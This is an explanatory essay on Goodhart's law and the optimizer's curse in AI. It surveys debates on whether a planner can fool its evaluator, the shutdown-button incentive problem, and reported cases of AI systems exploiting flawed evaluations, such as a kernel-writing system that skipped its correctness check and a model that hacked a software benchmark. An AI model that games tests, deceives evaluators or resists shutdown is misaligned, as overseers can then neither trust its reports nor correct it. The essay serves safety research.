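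Shah doubts that any design escapes this conflict. If people get an AI's values slightly wrong, the AI will look for plans that satisfy those values, and some of those plans will be bad for people. People then have to keep correcting the values while the AI pursues whatever they got wrong. An agent that values diamonds also has to guard against its own mistakes. If it finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities, it has to decide what still counts as a diamond, and its search for efficiency favours definitions that are too loose.

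The principle is also hard to put into practice, because it describes a good design without providing a way to build it. Arbital uses the example of an AI that fetches coffee and has a shutdown button. The AI can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, so an ordinary search for ways to get coffee will also find ways to keep the button from working. If the designers make the AI want to shut down whenever people want it to, the AI gains a reason to influence what people want. According to the article, preventing such searches is a major open problem.

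### Whether an evaluator can be good enough

Shah mainly disagrees about whether a planner could fool a competent evaluator. Suppose a planner proposes to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. An evaluator that sees only this plan may not know that the sequence is dangerous. But the planner had a reason for choosing that sequence, and an evaluator that could examine the planner's reasoning, or even its whole training history, might discover that reason. The problem of giving an evaluator this kind of access is called informed oversight, and Shah doesn't claim that anyone has solved it.

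Shah argues that the evaluator only has to be good enough that the planner it is judging can't find and exploit its errors. The evaluator could reject any plan that would make the planner more intelligent without improving the evaluator too. When it can't answer a question, it could favour plans that give people time to think.

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the evaluator were somewhat more intelligent than the planner. These figures are personal judgements.

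One proposal is to strengthen the evaluator and the planner together so that the evaluator stays ahead, since checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker reply that checking stops being easier when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs its plans to exploit that. They suspect that a person of ordinary intelligence could fool another such person who was grading their plans, and they see no reason for the contest to become fairer as both sides improve. But this doesn't answer Shah's point about access to the planner's reasoning, because a deceptive planner is much less dangerous when the evaluator can read that reasoning.

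The alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked why designers couldn't draw a clear boundary around adversarial plans, or around a larger set containing them all, and forbid everything inside it. Turner replied that an adversarial plan would be aimed at whatever boundary designers chose, and that researchers had spent more than ten years failing to find a safe one. Shimi answered that very few people had tried, which makes their failure weak evidence.

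A filter becomes part of the evaluator, because the planner now picks the highest-scored plan that passes it. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of adversarial plans, with an independent chance of missing each one. If there are 1,000 such plans, it catches them all 37% of the time. If there are 10,000, it does so about once in 22,000 times, and the planner will choose a missed plan if it outscores the honest ones. Shimi's larger set is more promising, because a rule that forbids every plan involving a message to the judge doesn't depend on recognizing which messages are deceptive. The rule would also forbid many good plans, so it is useful only if enough good ones remain.

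Shimi also asked whether an evaluator would be safe without any deceptive plans to score. Turner thought not, because an evaluator that scores one plan at a time may score them inconsistently. It might give 20 to a plan for helping at a soup kitchen without comparing it to a plan for political reform. The planner can then pick whichever plan happened to get a generous score. This is the ordinary optimizer's curse, which is much less serious than deliberate deception.

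Shah thinks we should accept the optimizer's curse, since the plan with the best predicted result is still the best choice. That agrees with the earlier result for equally noisy scores. But if good plans usually score 8 or 9, a score of 10 million is strong evidence that the evaluator has failed, and a different plan then has the best predicted result. Rejecting all scores above 10 would remove the plan that scored 10 million, but not a deceptive plan that scored 9.9.

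Turner replies that a small error is very different from the largest possible error. Somebody choosing between three research projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal. An exhaustive search, by contrast, looks for the plan with the most inflated score. Turner extends this to values in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, arguing that a person's liking for candy doesn't have to be perfect to lead to a lot of candy. Similarly, one person obsessed with pink diamonds and another obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds, even if they became superintelligent.

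Shah answers that training could produce errors much worse than a preference for the wrong colour. If the people training an AI mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the AI for it, they may create an AI that values pictures of diamonds. If they reward it for making pretty, transparent stones, it may eventually fill the universe with quartz. Such an AI would pursue the wrong goal as effectively as value-child pursues the right one.

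The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether training an AI to have good values requires an accurate evaluator. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and argues that an AI could acquire good values in training without it. Shah thinks that people can't instil good values unless they can judge an AI's behaviour accurately during training, and that an evaluator able to do this could also judge the AI's plans afterwards. But Shah admits that the two tasks may need different levels of accuracy. An evaluator 80% of the way to a solution might be enough to train value-child, while one that has to withstand evaluation-child might need to be more than 99% of the way there.

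## What happens when AI systems search harder against a flawed score

Turner, Baker and Shah argued mostly from thought experiments. Researchers can also test the effect of searching harder. They take an AI system with a flawed score, search more and more extensively for the highest-scoring output, and compare the results with a better standard, such as a human translation or the correct answer to a mathematics problem. In most of these experiments, the "plan" is text.

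### Exact search in machine translation

A neural translation system writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a translation's score is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible outputs of 20 tokens, so ordinary systems use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step.

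Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search, which always finds the translation the model rates most probable. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is less probable than a complete one it has already found, along with everything that starts with it. They used this search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU, in the last column, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

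| Search | Missed the top-scored output | Empty outputs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one partial translation) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search (ten) | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The highest-scored output was empty for about half the sentences. Beam search had hidden this flaw because it often failed to find the highest-scored output. Even when it kept a hundred partial translations at each step, it missed that output for 54% of sentences. Three other systems gave the empty output the highest score for 26% to 48% of sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences, and the highest-scored output was almost always empty for those of more than 40 tokens.

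The regret is large, because the system could produce a decent translation but exact search returned a blank. The blank is very probably also worse than a random draw from the system. Stahlberg and Byrne did not test random draws, but a blank can be the most probable single output and still be very rare, because the rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of other outputs. Disappointment has no clear meaning here because probability and translation quality are in different units.

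Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argued that even a perfectly trained model could have the same problem. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has probability ε/10, so the most probable output is bad only if ε is above 1/3. But a scientific paper might have 2^100 equally good abstracts. With 10 bad outputs again, the most probable abstract is bad if ε is above about 8 × 10^−30. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's most probable abstract is therefore a bad one, although only one in a trillion random samples from the model would be bad.

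The model's probabilities are correct in this example, but using them to measure quality is an error because it penalizes anything that people can say in many ways.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on larger language models. For LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, the top-scored response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. It was empty less often for two versions trained further to answer users, at 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. But Alpaca's top response to another 46 prompts was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

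An obvious repair is to forbid empty outputs. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as the original, many of the top-scored outputs were only slightly longer than that. Arbital warned about this pattern, in which penalizing the worst plan leads the planner to a very similar one. Fixing the exact length, so that the search compared only outputs of the same length, worked much better. On a subset of the sentences, exact search scored 37.9 when the output had to be as long as the human translation, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Yoshida and colleagues likewise found that the most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent, provided a complete sentence could fit.

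Wider beams can cause a milder version of the same failure. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) tested a 1.8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 28.7% of them without beam search, 29.3% with a beam of two, 27.7% with four and 22.5% with eight. A beam of eight did worse than no search, even though it should find answers to which the model assigns a higher probability.

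### Best-of-n with a learned reward model

Most work on harder search uses best-of-n with a reward model as the evaluator. It is expensive to have people judge enough answers to see when a larger n stops helping, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead of people.

This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers treated its scores as the true values. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers to each new prompt, the proxy chose the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

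Gao and colleagues measured the amount of search by the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the language model's ordinary ones, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this number, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over a random answer. The constant α gives the initial benefit of search, and β determines how quickly the benefit disappears. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

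Since d grows very slowly with n, the decline is gradual. If the peak is at n = 100, the formula gives these gains:

| Answers (n) | Gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 56% |
| 5.2 million | 0% |

In this example, choosing from n = 60,000 answers produces some regret and a lot of disappointment, because the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. The chosen answer is still much better than a random one. It would become worse than random only if the planner searched more than about five million answers and the formula still held at that scale.

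As reward models grew, β fell smoothly, so gold scores declined more slowly after the peak. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain these curves, because it would make the gold score rise for as long as the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues suspected that the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep preferring them after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger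 models.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

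The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M). If the growth were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise the peak gain by only 40%. A simple model explains why the returns are low. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about other answers. If the true values are normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. The same formula limited disappointment earlier, but here it limits the real gain.

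The exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, so the two fitted almost equally well. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences, ln M fitted that proxy slightly better. Both fitted far better than a straight line, which explained 57% of the variation without the noise.

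Gao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using one model as the standard for another. If the two share errors, the gold model will give high scores to some of the answers that exploit the proxy. Work on translation suggests that this matters. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) describes systems that choose among candidate translations with an automatic quality metric. The chosen translations scored higher on that metric and on similar ones, but human raters found them neither better nor worse than those from greedy search, the simplest alternative. Choosing with several metrics together produced better translations.

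### Best-of-n when the answers are checkable

In mathematics and programming, researchers can check the evaluator's choice against the right answer instead of relying on another model. Gui and colleagues did this in the tests described earlier, where the failures were all in code generation. With three of the reward models, accuracy on code was highest with no selection at all. One was InternLM2-7B, which produced the 17-point drop already mentioned. Choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs also lowered accuracy by 16.5 points with Starling-7B and 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B. In all three cases, the selected program was less likely to be correct than one picked at random. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so selection can lower accuracy even with a large reward model. With a fourth model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 points by n = 32.

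Gui and colleagues also tested larger searches, with 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline in accuracy when it scored the question and answer together. When one of them, Tulu, received only the answer, its accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of 64 and fell by 6 points by n = 256. This decline almost disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the change of format, and not just the missing question, may have been partly responsible. If so, a detail of how a program calls an evaluator can affect how many answers it can search before accuracy falls.

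*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Its reward models, which were near the top of a public ranking, gave correct answers higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the earlier crossover formula predicts, accuracy in some settings rose and then fell as n increased. But the chance that at least one of the n answers was correct kept rising, so the planner's regret grew.

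A reward model's average accuracy poorly predicts the results of such large searches, but the same work shows that it determines whether the smallest search helps. If the model prefers a right answer to a wrong one more than half the time on a particular problem, the higher-scored of two answers (best-of-2) is more likely to be right than a random answer.

Some systems use the evaluator to score partial solutions. They generate several possible next steps, keep the ones with the highest scores, and continue from there. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared this guided search with sampling whole solutions independently. Guided search did better with few samples, by more than 20% in some cases with a single sample. In one setting, independent sampling overtook it at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. Guided search fell further behind on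 harder problems. When an evaluator wrongly rejects a partial solution, the search loses every correct answer it could have led to, and more samples help only if some come from the rejected branches.

### Repeated attempts against imperfect tests

Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its output with the expected results. A language model can keep writing programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this method's accuracy has a ceiling if wrong programs can pass the tests.

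Suppose each attempt has a probability t of being correct and a probability f of being wrong but passing the tests anyway. If correct programs always pass, the chance that the first passing program is correct is

t / (t + f).

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so if t is 10% and f is 5%, the accepted program is correct 67% of the time whether the model is allowed ten attempts or ten million. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt will do better, however many attempts the weaker model gets.

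Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked them with a much larger set. Of the programs that passed the original tests, a higher proportion were wrong when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. In one task, the program had to keep only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

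The ceiling causes disappointment, because a program that passes every test still has a substantial chance of being wrong. But as long as correct programs always pass, a passing program is at least as likely to be correct as a random one, since t/(t + f) can't be less than t. In that respect, such tests are safer than the reward models that did worse than random on code.

More attempts can still do harm if using a wrong program is worse than having none. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and a wrong one a negative value. If that value is −4, a passing program is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. At −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested in this way, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

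A mixture of easy and hard tasks explains why there is a best number of attempts. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on an easy task and 0.5% on a hard one, and a 1% chance on either of producing a wrong program that passes the tests. After five attempts, the model has a passing program for 97% of the easy tasks and only 7% of the hard ones. After 200, it has one for 95% of the hard tasks, but two-thirds of those programs are wrong. If half the tasks are easy, and a correct program scores 1, a wrong one −4 and no program 0, the average score is +0.35 with five attempts and −0.66 with 200. The extra attempts go almost entirely to the hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

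Newer benchmarks that test AI agents on longer computer tasks have a related weakness. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five such benchmarks and found that leading models could cheat the tests on 323 (16%), given only the task description. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, wrong programs passed because the tests missed ordinary mistakes. A model that looks for a way to cheat can make f much larger, which lowers the ceiling.

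### Programs that exploited their own benchmark

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing faster kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. It used a language model to propose variants of a kernel, measured how fast they ran, and developed the best ones further. Sakana claimed the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code.

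Outside users could not reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct results. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, compared this to marking its own homework. A kernel that skips the calculation can be extremely fast, so a search for speed will favour it if it gets past the check.

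According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user reported that the system's code made training three times slower. If that is right, the disappointment was very large, because the search produced worse code than the code it was supposed to improve. This is only one user's measurement, and nobody compared the winning kernels with a random sample of the system's other attempts.

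The company Poolside noticed a similar problem before publishing any results. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, jumped by 20% over a weekend of training. The new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not improved in the same way, and staff soon found that the model was exploiting a flaw in the test environment. Training changes the model instead of selecting one output, but it also favours whatever raises the score.

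Comparing the score with results on tasks outside the search is a good way to detect such failures. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* makes this comparison for thousands of attempts by three leading models to improve kernels and algorithms. It evaluates the code on tasks that the agents can't access.

The Sakana and Poolside cases can both be explained without assuming that the system set out to deceive anyone, but more recent cases are harder to describe as accidents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports many cases from that year that look deliberate, with exploits that take more steps than before. One of its sources found that models had written out a rationale for the exploit in 72% of cases. Whether training gives models the goal of getting high scores is a separate question, but a model that can reason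 about its tests can find a flaw in them without millions of random attempts.

### Proof checkers

The results are very different when the evaluator makes almost no mistakes. A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical statement and its proof, both written in a formal language such as Lean, and verifies that every step follows from the rules. Stroebl and colleagues contrast proof checkers with unit tests because a proof that passes the checker is guaranteed to be correct. In their formula, f is therefore zero and the ceiling is 100%.

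Searching harder works well when a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. If one attempt in a thousand is a valid proof, there is a more than 99.99% chance that 10,000 independent attempts include at least one, and the checker will identify it. If another attempt in a thousand were wrong but passed anyway, about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong, however many attempts the system made. Rejecting some valid proofs is much less of a problem, because the system can usually find another one that passes.

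A checker also leaves a planner little to exploit. Like the program that checks sudoku grids, it doesn't have to predict anything about the world, and persuasive writing won't make it accept an invalid step.

The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what people meant. Suppose a mathematician wants a theorem about all numbers between 0 and 1 but swaps the limits, so the statement covers numbers greater than 1 and less than 0. There are no such numbers, so any claim about them is true, and a one-line proof will pass. Other mistakes are harder to notice. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a familiar formula may not mean what it usually does.

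The proof is valid for the statement the checker received, but it may be worthless for the original question. Harder search makes this more likely on difficult problems. If one attempt in a billion proves the intended theorem and one in a thousand exploits the typing mistake, almost every accepted proof will exploit the mistake. A person still has to check the formal statement, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

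## Treating the score as uncertain evidence

A planner can trust a proof checker's result, but most other scores are only evidence of how good a plan is. The planner can weigh that evidence against what it already knows about plans of the same kind. Smith and Winkler proposed this as the remedy for the optimizer's curse.

### Shrinking the score

Suppose the planner believes, before it sees any scores, that true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². This belief is called its prior. Each score is the true value plus normal noise with variance σ². When m is zero, as in the earlier formula for normal errors, a plan's expected true value is a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its score. For any other m, the same fraction applies to the score's distance from m. Adding m back gives the posterior mean, which is the planner's expectation of the true value once it has seen the score:

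E[V | U] = (τ²U + σ²m) / (τ² + σ²).

This is a weighted average of the score and the prior mean m. The noisier the score, the closer the result is to m, so statisticians call the correction shrinkage.

In the raffle described earlier, noisy widgets beat a valuable book because the winner compared raw estimates. Suppose the winner's prior for any prize has a mean of 5 and a variance of 9. A widget scores 14 with a noise standard deviation of 4, and a book scores 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The widget's score shrinks to (9 × 14 + 16 × 5)/25 = 8.2 and the book's to (9 × 10 + 1 × 5)/10 = 9.5, so the winner now takes the book.

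If all the scores are equally noisy and the prior is the same for every plan, shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing the choice.

### Why the corrected forecast is right on average

Let V̂(p) be the posterior mean of plan p's true value given all the scores, and let c be the plan with the highest V̂. The scores determine c, so once they are known, the planner's expectation of c's true value is V̂(c) by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore V̂(c) − V̂(c) = 0. This holds for every possible set of scores, so it also holds on average.

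Choosing the plan c with the highest posterior mean is also at least as good, on average, as any other rule that uses the same scores. If another rule, such as taking the highest raw score, picks plan j, the expected true value of j is V̂(j), which can't exceed V̂(c). Neither proof requires normal distributions.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, which gives both proofs, also describes a puzzle about them. If τ² is very large, the posterior mean almost equals the raw score, so a planner with this prior picks the plan with the highest raw score. The proof implies that it should expect no disappointment, yet planners that choose this way are disappointed on average.

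The proof averages over the planner's own prior. If the plans' true values varied enormously, the best plan would usually be so much better than the rest that noise would rarely change which plan scored highest. When the values vary less than the prior implies, the planner shrinks the scores too little and the guarantee fails.

A planner can estimate the prior from the scores. If scores for many similar plans have a variance of 25 and the noise has a variance of 16, the true values have a variance of about 9. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical method shrinks each score towards a mixture of the original prior mean and the average of the scores. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman recalls an article that corrected decision trees with a similar method and with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to measure the bias. These estimates come mostly from ordinary plans,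 though, so they may not fit the unusual plan that a wide search ends up choosing.

### Searching for mistakes in the correction

Suppose the raffle winner wrongly believes that the widget's noise has a standard deviation of 1, like the book's. The widget's score then shrinks only from 14 to (9 × 14 + 1 × 5)/10 = 13.1, and it wins again.

Such a mistake rarely matters in a short list of plans, but it matters more as the list grows. Suppose the planner has the right prior, with mean 5 and variance 9, and the right noise level of 1 for 999 plans in every thousand. For the other plan in each thousand, it uses a noise level of 1 when the true level is 4. The planner picks a mislabelled plan about 2% of the time when choosing from a thousand plans, about 64% of the time when choosing from a million, and almost always when choosing from a billion.

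With a billion plans, the planner expects a true value of about 27 and gets about 14. A planner that knew the right noise levels would have got about 22. The search selects the plans whose scores the planner trusts too much, because those scores stay very high after the correction.

A mistaken prior can also make the planner too sceptical. Under the same prior, a score of 50 with a noise level of 4 shrinks to 21. In a field where a few options really are worth many times more than the rest, a normal prior makes the planner treat those options' high scores as errors.

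### Knowing only that the score may be wrong

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks what an agent should do if it knows only that its score may differ from the true goal. The agent knows the score function U and has a probability distribution over possible error functions X, where the true goal is V = U − X. The distribution is symmetric, meaning each error function is as likely as its negative. The average error on every plan is therefore zero, and the average of V is U. As a result, the agent chooses the same plan it would choose if it were certain the score was correct.

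This is consistent with the case for shrinkage, because the noise there was symmetric around the true value, while Armstrong's uncertainty is symmetric around the score. For the widget that scored 14, his assumption makes true values of 10 and 18 equally likely. An agent that knows most prizes are worth about 5 should think 10 much more likely. The uncertainty cancels out in Armstrong's case only because the agent doesn't know which values are typical.

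In Armstrong's example, a nail factory's score is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes, and its true goal is the number of nails. The error is the number of pieces minus the number of nails. Under the symmetric distribution, the agent must treat the opposite error as equally likely, which would make the true goal twice the number of pieces, minus the number of nails, a goal nobody wants. Armstrong breaks the symmetry by adding the knowledge that people who worry about Goodhart's law expect maximizing the score to do worse than some default policy.

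Write π* for the policy with the highest score and π₀ for the default. The expectation is that V(π₀) > V(π*). Substituting U − X for V and rearranging gives

X(π*) − X(π₀) > U(π*) − U(π₀).

The right side can't be negative, so the error must grow by more than the score. Once the agent rules out every error function that violates this condition, the average error is no longer zero, and the agent maximizes the score minus that average. The restriction is tighter for a more powerful agent because it can reach a higher U(π*).

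An invented example shows the value and limits of this knowledge. Suppose the default policy scores 10 with no error, and π* scores 1,000 with an error equally likely to be +1,200 or −1,200. The true value of π* is then either −200 or 2,200, for an average of 1,000. If the agent knows that π* is worse than the default, the true value must be −200, so the agent avoids π*. But if another policy scores 999 and its error is unrelated, its expected value is still 999, so the agent chooses it. A commenter on Armstrong's post made this objection and added that one bit of information can't help much.

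Another commenter argued that an agent may not know when to stop even if it knows in detail what its score leaves out. It might know that the score omits one good thing that competes for the same resources, as beauty did in the happiness example. But it can't tell whether to stop at once, later or never unless it also knows how much of the resources is already in use and how valuable the missing thing is.

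### Several possible goals

An agent may have more specific doubts, such as which of two goals is the right one. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that can move between a left and a right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability that its goal is to spend turns on the left square and a 49.9% probability that its goal is to spend them on the right. To maximize its expected reward, it stays on the left forever and never pursues the second goal, which is only 0.2 percentage points less likely.

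Armstrong argues that this is still the right policy. Suppose a supporter of the right-hand goal had to choose a rule before learning which goal would be likelier. "Maximize the likelier goal" would give a 50% chance of full reward, while dividing the time equally would give slightly less than half the reward, because the robot wastes turns crossing between the squares. If this outcome looks like a failure, it must be because people know something about their goals that the example omits.

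One such fact is that good things usually have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. If the value of another turn on a square falls slowly, as 1/(log n + 1) after n turns, the robot's best policy is to keep returning to both squares forever, whatever their probabilities.

Compromise can also help. If a third square gives 0.7 per turn under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand goal, its expected reward is about 0.60, which beats 0.501 for staying on the left. But a square that gives 1.5 under the left-hand goal and −0.1 under the right-hand goal has an expected reward of about 0.70. The robot would choose that square, although its reward under the right-hand goal would then be lower than if it had ignored that goal.

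An easily satisfied goal can also dominate the expected value. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the true goal is human flourishing, which can reach at most 10, and gives a 1% probability to the number of smiles, which can reach 10^41. The expected value then depends almost entirely on smiles. Armstrong proposes putting all the candidate goals on a common scale, although he notes that none of the standard methods for doing this is ideal.

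Armstrong thinks there is little reason to fear Goodhart effects under these conditions if the agent maximizes the probability-weighted mixture of goals. But the list of candidates must also contain the right goal and must not give it an unfairly low probability, which he considers the hardest condition to ensure. Human values are complicated, so a learning method that favours simple explanations will tend to favour the wrong goals. Another limit, which Shah pointed out, is that Armstrong's robot can't learn anything more about its goal. An agent that can learn should usually gather information before committing.

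### What learning cannot correct

Yudkowsky's warning about such agents distinguishes three things:

- U is the agent's current estimate of what it should maximize.
- T is the formal target, meaning whatever the designers' rule tells the agent to estimate.
- V is what people truly value.

As the agent learns, U gets closer to T, but T gets no closer to V because the agent treats T as the definition of a right answer. If the designers' rule is wrong, better evidence only makes the agent more certain of a wrong goal.

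Before that happens, uncertainty can provide some protection. An agent that is unsure of its goal can be risk-averse and avoid plans that would be terrible under any plausible goal. Armstrong's robot would then avoid the square that is penalized under the second goal. But this protection depends on the agent being uncertain about the parts of its goal that are wrong.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose target is defined in terms of human brains. At first it knows little about brains, so it pays attention when people warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in detail and resolves its uncertainty. The best action under the target as written turns out to be giving people heroin, because that is what brains most strongly want. People shout at the AI to stop, but it learns nothing new about the target from their shouting. The target was wrong from the beginning, and the AI had avoided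 acting on the mistake only because it didn't know enough about brains.

The designers could instead choose a target that even a very intelligent AI can't become sure about. But if no evidence can settle the question, someone shouting "stop" isn't evidence either. They could also make the AI extremely cautious, but then it might never act. Its programmers would be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and a powerful search would find the cases that only seem safe. The mislabelled plans in the earlier example pose the same problem, because they combine a large error with high confidence.

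### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

A pessimistic planner scores each plan by a low estimate of its value instead of an average one. Let L be such an estimate, and suppose that L never exceeds V for any plan. If c is the plan with the highest L and b is the truly best plan, the general limit on regret given earlier leads to

V(b) − V(c) ≤ V(b) − L(b).

The regret is at most the amount by which the planner underrates the best plan, no matter how badly the original evaluator overrates the others. However, the planner may pass over an excellent plan because its value is too uncertain.

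L is often the score minus a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. With a multiple of 1, L is 14 − 4 = 10 for the widget and 10 − 1 = 9 for the book, so the widget still ranks first. With a multiple of 2, L is 6 for the widget and 8 for the book, so the book ranks first.

The guarantee also becomes harder to achieve as the search grows. If the noise is normal, subtracting two standard deviations leaves 2.3% of plans, or about 23,000 in a million, with a lower estimate that is still too high. The planner has to subtract about 5.3 standard deviations for a 93% chance that none of the million lower estimates is too high, and it must have the right standard deviation for every plan.

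Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, studied a milder rule that limits how far the planner can shift towards options with noisy scores. In a simulated choice among three options, the ordinary method did worse than choosing at random in 39% of trials, compared with 0.15% for the method that accounted for noise. Assuming independent normal errors with known variances, they prove that their rule is never more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the starting policy. However, the safer policy can do worse than the ordinary one when the scores happen to be accurate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly proves that pessimistic selection can beat ordinary best-of-n, in a model where true value is a linear function of normally distributed features.

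### Asking several evaluators

Banerjee and colleagues also trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave noticeably different scores to the same answer. This suggests that uncertainty can be estimated in practice by training several evaluators, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their scores differ.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the lowest score prevents overrating as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. The average can still be too high if a single model badly overrates it.

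Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five reward models and reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. In searches of up to 12,500 answers, selecting by the average score eventually led to worse choices, but the two cautious rules did not. With the reversed labels, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75% over single models. When they trained a language model on the scores instead of selecting answers, the cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent it completely.

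Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different language models scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. On one summarization task, summaries chosen by an ensemble of reward models from different language models beat the language model's ordinary output 90% of the time, compared with 87% for an ensemble from one language model and 85% for a single reward model. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble generally worked less well than the other rules for combining scores.

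Training against the ensembles also exposed errors that every member shared. The share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50%. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Ensembles can detect uncertainty near their training examples, but far from those examples all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The cautious rules don't help then, because there is no disagreement to penalize.

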